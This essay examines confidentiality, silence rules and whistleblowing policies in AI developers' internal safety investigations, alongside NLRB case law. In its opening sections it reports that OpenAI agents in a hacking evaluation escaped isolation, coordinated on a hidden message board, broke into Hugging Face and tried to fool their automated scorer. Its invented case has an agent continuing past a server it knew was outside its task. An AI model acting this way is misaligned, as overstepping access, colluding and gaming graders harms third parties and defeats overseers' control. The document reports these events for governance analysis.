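# Confidentiality and disclosure rules for internal AI safety investigations and whistleblowing

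## Internal safety investigations and what is kept secret in them

When an AI system causes harm, or comes close to it, the company that built the system usually investigates the matter itself, because its staff have the logs and know how they set the system up, and often nobody outside has noticed the problem yet. They read the records, interview colleagues and write down their findings. Confidentiality and disclosure rules determine what the people involved may say about the incident, to whom, and who gets to decide. For example, they determine whether the engineer who noticed the problem can discuss it with a friend on another team, and whether a researcher can repeat to a regulator what she told the company's investigators. Companies write some of these rules into policies and employment contracts, and investigators announce others at the start of an interview. Statutes override both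 kinds in some cases.

Developers mostly decide what is kept secret in their internal safety investigations. They have less control over whether the public learns that an incident happened, because a runaway system tends to end up on other people's computers, and the owners can talk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, mentions that agents built by OpenAI hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months, and independent researchers made it public. Nolan's claim that AI labs alone determine, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents is therefore too strong when applied to whether an incident happened. It is much closer to the truth for the cause, because the evidence about why a system misbehaved is in the developer's logs, and outsiders see only what the developer releases.

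### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 made these questions urgent. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with certain safeguards switched off, in a test environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models ran as agents, meaning that they operated software on their own to pursue a task over many steps. Starting on 8 July, agents got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July; according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own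 network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and informed the public on 21 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

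Both reports describe what the agents did in much more detail than what people did. OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, eleven days before the escape. Responders traced the alert to a run of the same evaluation, whose agents were already using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stated more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Neither inquiry set out to establish why the staff gave that advice or whether anyone objected. OpenAI confined its report to technical lessons and said that it was reviewing its response processes separately. METR's assignment did not cover OpenAI's own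 investigation.

### Four kinds of inquiry

People use the one word "investigation" for inquiries that ask different things and can end very differently for those who answer the questions.

An *incident investigation* is meant to establish what an AI system did, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Much of the evidence comes from machines. METR worked from the contents of the message board and some 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and written-out reasoning. Shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to study the worst of them for the "motives" behind the behaviour and the training that produced them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted outside researchers to lead these studies or at least review them. *Exploring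 Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists what one lab's incident process can lead to, and punishing someone is not included. The listed outcomes are undoing the consequences, patching security or monitoring, changing the training, doing further research, and making a public statement.

A *misconduct investigation* examines whether a person broke a law or a company rule, and it can lead to discipline, including dismissal. It may require the same facts as an incident investigation. A researcher who would freely tell an engineer on the incident team that he misread an alert may want a lawyer present before telling someone who can fire him.

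A *leak investigation* is a misconduct investigation into who passed company information to outsiders. It differs from other misconduct investigations because the suspected offence is talking, and investigators may look for evidence in private communications. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and examined their chats with an outside researcher, a week before the company dismissed them. OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part; the researchers dispute this account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, though OpenAI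 has not linked the dismissals to that work.

The *review of a concern* begins when an employee reports that something is unsafe or breaks a rule. The company then has to find out whether the employee is right and decide what to do about it. The concern may be about a planned release or the design of a future model, so no incident need have occurred. The lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has a channel on its internal chat platform for reporting worrying model behaviour and a separate channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance. The separation is sensible because employees who report noncompliance are nearly always accusing someone, often someone senior to them, while those who report odd model behaviour usually aren't.

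### An invented case

One event can lead to all four inquiries. Suppose a developer is testing an agent on hacking tasks over a weekend. On Monday, an engineer reviewing the network records sees that the agent reached another company's server and read files there. She reports it, and the developer opens an incident investigation. The investigators interview her, the researcher who set up the test, and the manager who let it continue after an earlier alert. Their draft finding is that a misconfigured firewall let the agent reach the outside server.

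The engineer thinks the draft plays down the cause. She has read the agent's transcript, in which the agent notes that the server is outside its task and then carries on. She writes to the head of safety that the firewall explains how the agent could get out but not why it did, and that the developer plans to release the same model in six weeks. The head of safety now has a concern to review. Meanwhile, the investigators notice that the manager did not stop the test at the first alert, as company rules required, so the personnel department opens a misconduct investigation. Then an outside safety researcher calls the press office to ask about the transcript, and the security team starts looking for a leak.

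Within a month, the developer is running four inquiries with the same three witnesses and mostly the same records. The engineer is in the most awkward position. She witnessed the incident, raised the concern, and is a possible witness against the manager. She is also the first person the security team will suspect, because everybody knows she was unhappy with the draft. She may be wrong about the cause, too. The investigators may have read fifty other transcripts in which agents met the same open firewall and turned back, which would make hers the exception, but she can't know that unless someone is allowed to tell her.

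A developer and an outside investigator can disagree about why an incident happened. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a benchmark. A month later, after reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents had mostly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two explanations call for different fixes. A developer can respond to theft by securing the answers, but this does little if hundreds of agents organise themselves to deceive whatever grades them. In that case, the developer has to examine how it trained them.

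### What may be kept secret

Confidentiality in an investigation can cover the name of the person who reported, witness statements, logs and other records, the findings, and technical secrets. The reasons for confidentiality differ for each, so a rule that suits one may be useless or harmful for another.

Reporter confidentiality is the duty not to reveal who raised a concern, and it often requires more than leaving out the name. In the invented case, only one engineer was checking network records on Monday morning, so a summary that gives the time and place of the discovery identifies her to everyone on the team. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incident reports for AI agents, recommends that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to hold a fair number of reports. This protects people but removes detail that would help an investigator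 learn how the incident happened.

Confidentiality of witness statements can mean two things. The company can promise not to pass on what a researcher said, which protects him. It can also restrict him by forbidding him to tell anyone what he said or that an interview took place. This second kind of confidentiality is a silence rule, which is a duty on employees not to discuss an investigation or their part in it.

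Outsiders ask for logs first. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had yet to release the relevant logs, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote on 9 September that OpenAI might also have limited the independent audit. Both complaints have merit, since the logs are the only record of what the agents did and in what order. But nobody could have published the logs unedited, because the agents had posted working passwords and access keys to Hugging Face's systems on their message board, along with attack methods that other people could have copied. A developer has good reason to hold such material back for a time, but that justifies removing it from the logs more than withholding the logs altogether.

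An investigation's findings exist in several versions. METR wrote private reports for OpenAI before the public one, and a company's own inquiry will go through drafts. For the engineer in the invented case, the drafts matter more than the final text because she objects to a choice someone made while writing.

Technical secrets, meaning a model's design, size and training methods, are the hardest to keep separate because they appear throughout the other material. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, where some of the others are paraphrased. It also had part of the name that one agent had given itself redacted for the same reason. METR stated that, apart from what it flagged in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.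 *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that companies afraid of exposing intellectual property will also under-report incidents, but its example is the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. The analogy is plausible, but it is not a measurement of what AI developers do.

### Whom a rule binds, towards whom, and until when

Besides what must be kept secret, a confidentiality rule sets who must keep it secret, from whom, and for how long. For example, a rule might forbid an engineer to discuss her interview with anyone except the investigators until they have signed the report. Allowing her to speak to a regulator as well, or removing the end date, would change the rule's effects and might change its legal standing.

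A confidentiality rule can bind the witnesses, the investigators, the managers who receive the findings, or an outside assessor, which is an independent body with access to a developer's systems or records to examine their safety. The rule places little burden on investigators, who need to know a great deal but have little need to talk about it. It is a heavier burden for a witness, who often wants to talk about her own work and how she was treated.

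Confidentiality rules can depend on who receives the information as well as who shares it. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in autumn 2026 that its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it said carried a high risk of leaking. Under this rule, an engineer can discuss an architecture with a colleague who works on it but not with a METR assessor. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes a similar approach for incident reports, in which the level of detail would depend on whether a report goes to the public, to people who need to reproduce the incident, or to a court.

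The owner of the damaged system is easy to overlook as a recipient of confidential information, but contacting the owner solved the July 2026 case. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after an intrusion into its own systems, and that its inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's account shows that the two companies learned they were investigating the same event only by comparing confidential evidence. If OpenAI had barred its responders from speaking to outsiders until they had finished their findings, each company would have continued for a while with only its own evidence.

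The end date is the part of a secrecy rule that is easiest to leave out. Secrecy about an unrepaired software flaw naturally ends when the flaw is repaired. OpenAI told the maker of the package service about one such flaw on 6 July and described it publicly in August. Secrecy during interviews keeps witnesses from adjusting their stories to one another, so it is no longer needed after the last interview. A statute can also impose a date on a company. According to the summary in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, requires them to report certain safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent threat. A trade secret may have no end date, and if a company puts the whole investigation under its trade-secret terms, the same applies to the findings.

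Somebody also needs the authority to choose and change these settings. After the July attack, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides what in a misalignment incident. Its examples were pausing the activity, isolating systems, containment, notifying affected parties and returning to normal operation, but not deciding what employees may say. In the invented case, the developer has not thought about this either. It has told the three witnesses only to "keep this confidential". The engineer cannot tell from this whether she may write to the board's safety committee, consult a lawyer or call the state's regulator, or whether the instruction will still hold next year. If she is cautious, she will read it as broadly as possible and tell no one.

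## Hiding who reported and forbidding participants to talk

The instruction to "keep this confidential" is unclear partly because it can mean either reporter confidentiality, which binds the company, or a silence rule, which binds its employees. The engineer in the invented case can give up reporter confidentiality whenever she likes, for example by telling her team that she wrote to the head of safety, but she cannot release herself from a silence rule.

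A company does not have to silence everybody else to keep a promise to hide a reporter's name. The promise covers only who reported, and the company can protect that mostly by controlling its own investigators. They can tell the name to very few people, leave it out of the files that witnesses see, and word their questions so as not to give her away. The researcher who set up the test can tell a friend on another team that investigators asked him about a firewall, and this exposes no one. A general ban would also stop the engineer herself from talking about her own report, in exchange for a protection that she may not want.

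The two duties overlap when a witness could name the reporter. Suppose the researcher sat next to the engineer on Monday morning and watched her find the suspicious entry. He can tell who reported it without hearing it from the company, so the company's promise to her does little to protect her unless he keeps quiet too. The company therefore has a good reason to ask him not to identify her, except to an authority or court entitled to know. It can also tell everyone not to try to find out who reported. Both instructions leave the researcher free to talk about what he did that weekend, what he told the investigators and whether he thinks their draft is wrong. Protecting the reporter does not justify a wider ban. A company may have other grounds for one, such as keeping witnesses from matching their stories, but whether the law permits it is a separate question.

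### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that a few months earlier, insiders had complained that the company's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced the original three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. The new policy separates reports of misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct covers breaches of law or company policy, as well as health and safety risks at work. AI safety concerns are good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI promises considerably more to people who report misconduct than to people who raise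 AI safety concerns.

The confidentiality clause applies to both kinds. OpenAI promises to share what a reporter provides, including names, only with a limited number of people who need to know. It does not specify who decides who needs to know, and in most countries it does not promise to ask the reporter first. An appendix gives reporters in the European Union more protection than an employee in San Francisco has. Unless the law requires disclosure, OpenAI needs the reporter's explicit consent before it reveals her identity, or any information from which somebody could deduce it, to anyone beyond authorised staff. Such information would include the time and place of the engineer's discovery.

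Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which accepts written and spoken reports and lets OpenAI ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to provide an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving harassment and retaliation, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has punished them for speaking up. OpenAI sets no such targets for AI safety concerns and commits only to telling the reporter once the review has ended. In the hypothetical case, the developer plans to release the model in six weeks, so under these terms the engineer might not get an answer until after the release.

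OpenAI also states that its review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation. The compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is already happening, or take the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This is defensible, because a dispute about what a transcript means involves no accusation, and colleagues would become guarded if the company treated it as a case against someone. But the reviewers do not commit to finding out whether the engineer is right. The label also weakens the policy's ban on retaliation for "participating in an investigation". If the review is not an investigation, an expert who backs the engineer when consulted has to rely on the vaguer protection for helping someone else raise a concern.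 OpenAI may well regard him as covered, but he can't be sure from the text.

The border between the two tracks is also unclear. OpenAI counts noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for managing severe risks, as an AI safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. This rewards people for turning a technical objection into an accusation, because an engineer who reports that her manager knowingly broke the framework gets an update within 30 days, while there is no deadline for an update if she reports only that a planned release breaks it.

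Under the policy, OpenAI staff may report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. Examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and a hotline run by California's attorney general. Neither METR nor a newspaper counts as an authority in this sense, and the policy covers almost no one outside government. Only the EU appendix mentions protection for going public, in narrow circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public.

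OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including leaks to the media, among its examples of misconduct that staff should report. A company can forbid leaks and still welcome reports to regulators without contradicting itself. But the policy does not define confidential information or identify who can authorise a disclosure, and a safety researcher whose job includes talking to outside researchers needs to know both. OpenAI said it dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for an offence of this kind, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property and that OpenAI had faulted him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

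OpenAI's thirteen-page policy has no rule on what participants may say about an investigation. Its need-to-know clause protects reporters' confidentiality by governing what OpenAI does with a report, but a nervous witness could easily read it as an instruction to stay silent. OpenAI may have no silence rule, investigators may announce one at the start of each interview, or one may follow from the confidentiality terms in employment contracts. A witness who has read the policy still does not know whether he can tell a colleague that he gave an interview.

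### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic was slower to publish and has published less. For an assessment dated November 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but had not made it public. It published one in December. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, describes its contents in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March, according to the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

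The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's public commitments on managing severe risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. The revision added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally would suit the engineer in the invented case, who has doubts about a draft and may not want to accuse anyone.

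At Anthropic, her complaint might fall outside the scope of the anonymous channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes that channel as specifically for potential violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and investigators misreading a transcript is not obviously a violation. The document also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it does not describe the forum as anonymous. Neither AIWI nor the Future of Life Institute mentions a clause in Anthropic's policy about what participants may discuss.

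### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

These three have published only parts of their policies. For the November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute asked Google DeepMind whether its whistleblowing policy was public. Google DeepMind answered yes, linked to Google's code of conduct, and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute was right not to accept this as a public policy, because the code sets out channels and forbids retaliation but leaves the detail to documents that outsiders cannot read. In the same questionnaire, Google DeepMind claimed the strongest timetable on offer: acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30, an outcome within 90, and the right to go to regulators if the company missed these dates.

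xAI answered that its policy was not public. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter, and when the institute asked which forms of retaliation the policy explicitly prohibited, from dismissal to legal action, xAI ticked "none of the above". It has stated publicly that employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.

Only the people covered by Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy can read it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Meta is also drafting a procedure that would let employees report AI risks confidentially or anonymously. Every report would end up with the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. A report from a researcher in either executive's organisation would therefore reach the people best placed to recognise who wrote it.

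AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for all these companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI Companies*, its appeal, argues that such policies contain procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets. It quotes one insider who knew little about their employer's procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". If the policies were published, employees could read them without drawing attention to themselves by asking. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, answered Transformer's questions about whether it would publish its policy. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

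### Scoring the policies

The Future of Life Institute rates companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, in five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, the investigation process, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI. It uses public documents and the companies' answers to its questionnaire, and gives no points where it has no information. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June.

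| Developer | What outsiders can read | Nov. 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Statement on reports to government agencies | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores are precise enough to separate xAI from the leaders but not to rank the top three. In July the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that and the institute had given it ten in November. The institute also gave Google ten on all four AI-specific items but nine for the group. With these two anomalies corrected, Google would lead with about 5.8, and Anthropic and OpenAI would be nearly tied at about 5.6.

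Some full marks are also too generous. OpenAI received ten for acknowledging reports within seven days and ten for giving feedback within three months, although its targets do not apply to AI safety concerns. Google received zero and two on the same items in November for its timetable, and the institute did not explain why. More fundamentally, a company can score well on answers that nobody outside it can verify. Anthropic scored 4.7 in November, before it had published a policy, and Meta's score more than doubled once it answered the questionnaire.

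None of the 29 items concerns what participants in an investigation may discuss. The closest item asks whether non-disclosure agreements exempt safety-related whistleblowing, and an agreement can include that exemption while still forbidding two engineers to discuss their interviews with each other. In the November questionnaire, OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but did not restrict internal reports or reports to regulators. Google DeepMind gave much the same answer. Anthropic said its agreements contained no clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns.

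AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary review dated 27 January, is a narrower and closer reading of OpenAI's policy. It found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of the thirteen recommendations that AIWI and outside experts had made on the 2024 version, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy when AIWI's findings arrived, so one can't tell from the review how much the criticism changed the policy.

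The two assessments disagree about reporter confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI ten out of ten for it, whereas AIWI listed it as a remaining gap because the rule on consent appears only in the EU appendix. AIWI has the stronger case, at least for staff outside Europe. It also found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, for which the institute had again awarded full marks. OpenAI's text says that it may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations, but this does not give employees a channel they can choose. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do things that it has not written down. AIWI is a campaigner too: *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) uses OpenAI's October dismissals to argue against leaving safety to the companies.

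### Anonymity in a team of ten

In a confidential report, the company knows the reporter's name and promises to hide it, while in an anonymous report it never receives the name. Companies do not always offer both. In the November 2025 answers, OpenAI and Anthropic said they protect anonymous reporters by technical means and keep the identities of named reporters confidential, while Google DeepMind selected an option that covered only the technical protection.

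Confidentiality depends on everyone who learns the reporter's name keeping it secret, and a court or regulator may be able to compel the company to reveal it. Anonymity avoids both problems, but investigators cannot question the reporter in person, so a two-way channel is very important. If the company later dismisses her, she may also struggle to prove that her report was the reason, because the company can claim not to have known it was hers.

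The case for anonymity is still strong for people who fear punishment. According to US Securities and Exchange Commission figures cited by AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These percentages describe different groups, so the gap between them doesn't measure how dangerous it is to report internally. Some gap is to be expected, though, because an employer can only punish a reporter it has identified, and someone who goes straight to a regulator may stay unknown.

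California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but such a channel removes only the reporter's name, which does little for someone whom colleagues can identify by elimination. If an anonymous report comes from a team of ten and the manager knows nothing else, each member has a 10% probability of being the author. Suppose one engineer has openly objected to the draft findings, and the manager thinks she is nine times as likely as any one of her colleagues to have written the report. Her probability rises to 9/(9 + 9), or one half. If the report also mentions a log entry that only she and two others had seen, it rises to 9/(9 + 2), or about 82%. In a group of 1,000 possible authors, the same open objection alone would leave her at 9/(9 + 999), or under 1%.

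The numbers are invented, but they show why a promise not to look at metadata gives so little protection in a small team. The manager doesn't need metadata and may not even have to ask, because colleagues who didn't write the report will often say so, and each truthful denial leaves fewer suspects. The engineer then has to lie or stand out by staying silent.

She can leave out details that point to her, but OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a misconduct report further if the report is too vague. The investigators can help hide her identity without requiring anyone else on the team to keep quiet. They can ask for a whole quarter's network records from several teams, so that their request doesn't reveal which Monday interests them. They can also keep the report from her manager and pass on only the questions that he has to answer.

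A manager who tries to guess who reported may also guess wrong and punish an employee who reported nothing. OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action that is taken because someone exercised rights under the policy or that is intended to discourage people from raising concerns. The wrongly suspected employee exercised no rights, so they would have to argue that the manager intended to discourage others from raising concerns.

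## Categorical rules and rules justified case by case

A company that has a reason to keep its witnesses quiet, such as stopping them from matching their stories, can use one of two kinds of rule. A *categorical rule* imposes silence in advance on a whole class of investigations. It may be in the staff handbook, or investigators may recite it at the start of every interview. A *case-by-case rule* imposes silence only after the company has stated why a particular investigation needs it. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US federal agency that protects the right of private-sector employees to act together, has changed which kind it favours twice since 2015, and its chief prosecutor is now asking for a third change.

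The right comes from Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which lets most private-sector employees act together for their "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, including by discussing pay, working conditions and discipline with one another. An employer can break the law merely by having a rule that interferes with this right, because employees who fear for their jobs will obey the rule even if no one enforces it.

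### Banner Estrella: a reason for every investigation

In *Banner Estrella Medical Center* (2015), the Board considered spoken instructions not to discuss an ongoing investigation with colleagues. It held that employees have a right to discuss disciplinary investigations of themselves or their co-workers, and that an employer needs a justification that outweighs this right to restrict such discussion. The employer had to point to dangers in the investigation at hand: witnesses who needed protection, or a risk of destroyed evidence, fabricated testimony or a cover-up.

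The Board used "or" in one passage and "and" in another, so it was unclear whether an employer had to show one of these dangers or all four. Under "or", a developer could have silenced witnesses simply because they seemed likely to tailor their statements. Under "and", it would also have had to show that the logs were at risk and that somebody needed protection, which few incident investigations could satisfy. The NLRB's *Apogee Retail LLC d/b/a Unique Thrift Store* (2019) settled on "and", because the 2015 majority had claimed to be reaffirming an older decision that used that word. That reading has some support, but it also suited the new majority, which was about to overrule the 2015 decision as too strict.

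Board member Philip Miscimarra dissented from part of Banner Estrella. He objected that the Board disregarded the employer's interest in a sound investigation until the employer proved a specific danger, so it never really weighed that interest against the employees' interest. He was right about how the test worked, but whether that is a fault depends on whether a company should have to give a reason before it limits a right or only when somebody complains. The courts did not settle that question. A federal appeals court refused to enforce Banner Estrella in 2017, but on other grounds, and in an earlier case it had declined to endorse the Board's demand for specific evidence of danger.

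### Apogee Retail: silence while the investigation is open

Apogee Retail, which ran second-hand shops, stated in its code of conduct that it expected people who reported misconduct or gave interviews to "maintain confidentiality". Another rule made unauthorised discussion of an investigation with colleagues an offence that could lead to dismissal. The company had never punished anyone under either rule. In December 2019 the Board overruled Banner Estrella by three votes to one and held that employers may maintain such rules as long as they apply only to open investigations. The NLRB's press release, *Board Approves Greater Confidentiality in Workplace Investigations* (2019), called these rules "presumptively lawful", but the decision placed them in a category of rules that are always lawful to maintain.

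That category came from *Boeing* (2017). The Board had decided in that case to weigh a neutral rule's effect on Section 7 rights against the employer's justifications, and then to sort rules by type into those that are always, sometimes or never lawful. The Board found that requiring silence during an open investigation had a "comparatively slight" effect on employees and strong justifications. Silence stops the first witness from telling the others what investigators will ask. It also helps investigators collect accounts while memories are fresh, encourages people to report problems without fear, and keeps sensitive personal information from spreading.

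The NLRB added two arguments against case-by-case rules. First, an employer cannot know at the outset whether witnesses will lie or destroy evidence. It needs a preliminary investigation to find out, and by then the first witnesses have already talked. Second, a categorical rule protects a witness who would rather stay quiet. If colleagues press her to reveal what investigators asked, she can reply that she would lose her job for answering.

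All this had little factual support. Apogee Retail listed episodes in which the lack of a silence rule had hurt an investigation, such as witnesses agreeing on a story beforehand and an employee resigning for fear of retaliation. But the Board decided the case on an agreed record without a hearing, and its own prosecutor took no position on whether the company's examples were true. Nobody compared these episodes with investigations that went well even though people talked.

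The Board's majority also claimed that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination, endorsed blanket confidentiality rules. In the guidance the majority quoted, the Commission told employers to promise to protect the confidentiality of harassment allegations as far as possible. The majority used this guidance on reporter confidentiality to justify a silence rule. It argued that a company cannot responsibly promise secrecy while witnesses remain free to talk, but that holds only for witnesses who know the reporter's name.

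The permission in Apogee Retail covered only participants in an investigation, and no rule could stop employees from filing charges or complaints with government agencies. Participants also had to remain free to discuss the underlying event, as long as they did not disclose anything they had learned or provided in the investigation. This last freedom may be almost useless to a central witness. The engineer in the invented case told the investigators everything she had seen in the network records on Monday morning, so on a literal reading she may not discuss any of it.

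Apogee Retail's rules did not qualify because they had no end date. The Board sent the case back to determine whether the company had good reasons for demanding silence after an investigation closed.

Lauren McFerran, the only dissenter, objected that the majority had approved every rule of this type, regardless of its wording. She also thought that employees outside an investigation could read the company's rules as applying to them. The majority answered that no reasonable employee would read the rules that way.

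### Stericycle: the narrowest rule that will do

In August 2023, when McFerran chaired the Board, a majority of three adopted much of her view in the NLRB's *Stericycle, Inc* (2023). Under its two-step test, the prosecutor must first show that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their Section 7 rights. The Board judges this from the position of an employee who depends on the job, has no legal training and is considering an activity that the Act protects. If such an employee could reasonably read the rule as banning that activity, the Board presumes the rule unlawful, even if a harmless reading is just as reasonable and the employer meant no harm. The employer can then rebut this presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest and that no narrower rule would do so.

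The Stericycle majority reasoned mainly that employees read rules cautiously because a mistake can cost them their income. It also rejected approving rules by type. Boeing, a defence contractor that handled classified material, had banned cameras at work for reasons that few other employers share. The Board had nonetheless declared such bans lawful for all employers, and later applied the same reasoning to a mobile phone retailer. Some AI companies also hold secrets that foreign governments might try to steal. Under Stericycle, a developer can rely on that fact, but it has to prove it and connect it to the rule in question.

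In dissent, Marvin Kaplan argued that the majority had invented an employee who finds threats everywhere, whom he compared to the plaintiff with an "eggshell skull" in injury law. He said such a person could take offense at almost any general rule, and an employer could hardly ever prove that no narrower wording would work. His example was a rule against being unable or unwilling to work harmoniously with colleagues. Most people would read it as a demand for civility, but he expected the majority to presume it unlawful because a union campaign can cause disharmony. The majority replied that a reading must be reasonable, not merely conceivable, and that outcomes would become predictable as decisions accumulated. Kaplan's complaint is strongest for employers who must write a rule before those decisions exist. It is weaker for rules requiring silence about investigations, because an employer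 can easily narrow them by specifying the topic, the people bound and an end date.

When the Board rejected Apogee Retail in Stericycle, it told the judge to apply its new test, rather than Banner Estrella, to the company's rule on the confidentiality of harassment complaints. Both tests are "case by case", but Banner Estrella required the employer to justify confidentiality in each investigation, whereas under Stericycle the Board examines each rule. A standing rule can survive if the employer shows that no narrower rule would meet its needs. An obvious narrower alternative is a rule requiring a stated reason each time, so the employer would have to explain why that wouldn't work. The best explanation available is probably the argument in Apogee Retail that nobody knows at the start of an investigation whether confidentiality will be needed.

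The developer in the invented case told its witnesses to "keep this confidential". The engineer could reasonably read this as forbidding her to ask a colleague whether investigators had treated him fairly, and the developer could easily have been more precise. The instruction would therefore be hard to defend under Stericycle. It would not help the developer that she was free to ask what the instruction meant because, as the NLRB noted in Stericycle, an employee who has to ask whether a rule covers protected activity reveals that she is considering it.

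### The law in December 2026

The president appoints the Board's members and its general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor and decides which cases to bring. The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, has made it less likely that an employer will face a case merely for having a bad rule. In a memorandum of 27 February, *Case Handling Guidance*, Carey (2026) told regional offices to seek settlements when nobody had enforced the rule and there was no evidence that it had affected employees. If the employer agrees to change or withdraw the rule, the office should ask for the charge to be withdrawn. Offices should concentrate on clear violations, such as outright bans on discussing wages, and not pursue a rule simply because it is vague. A developer with an overbroad silence rule that it has not enforced can thus expect, at worst, to have to rewrite it. The guidance is about unenforced rules,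 so dismissing someone for breaking the rule would be a different kind of case.

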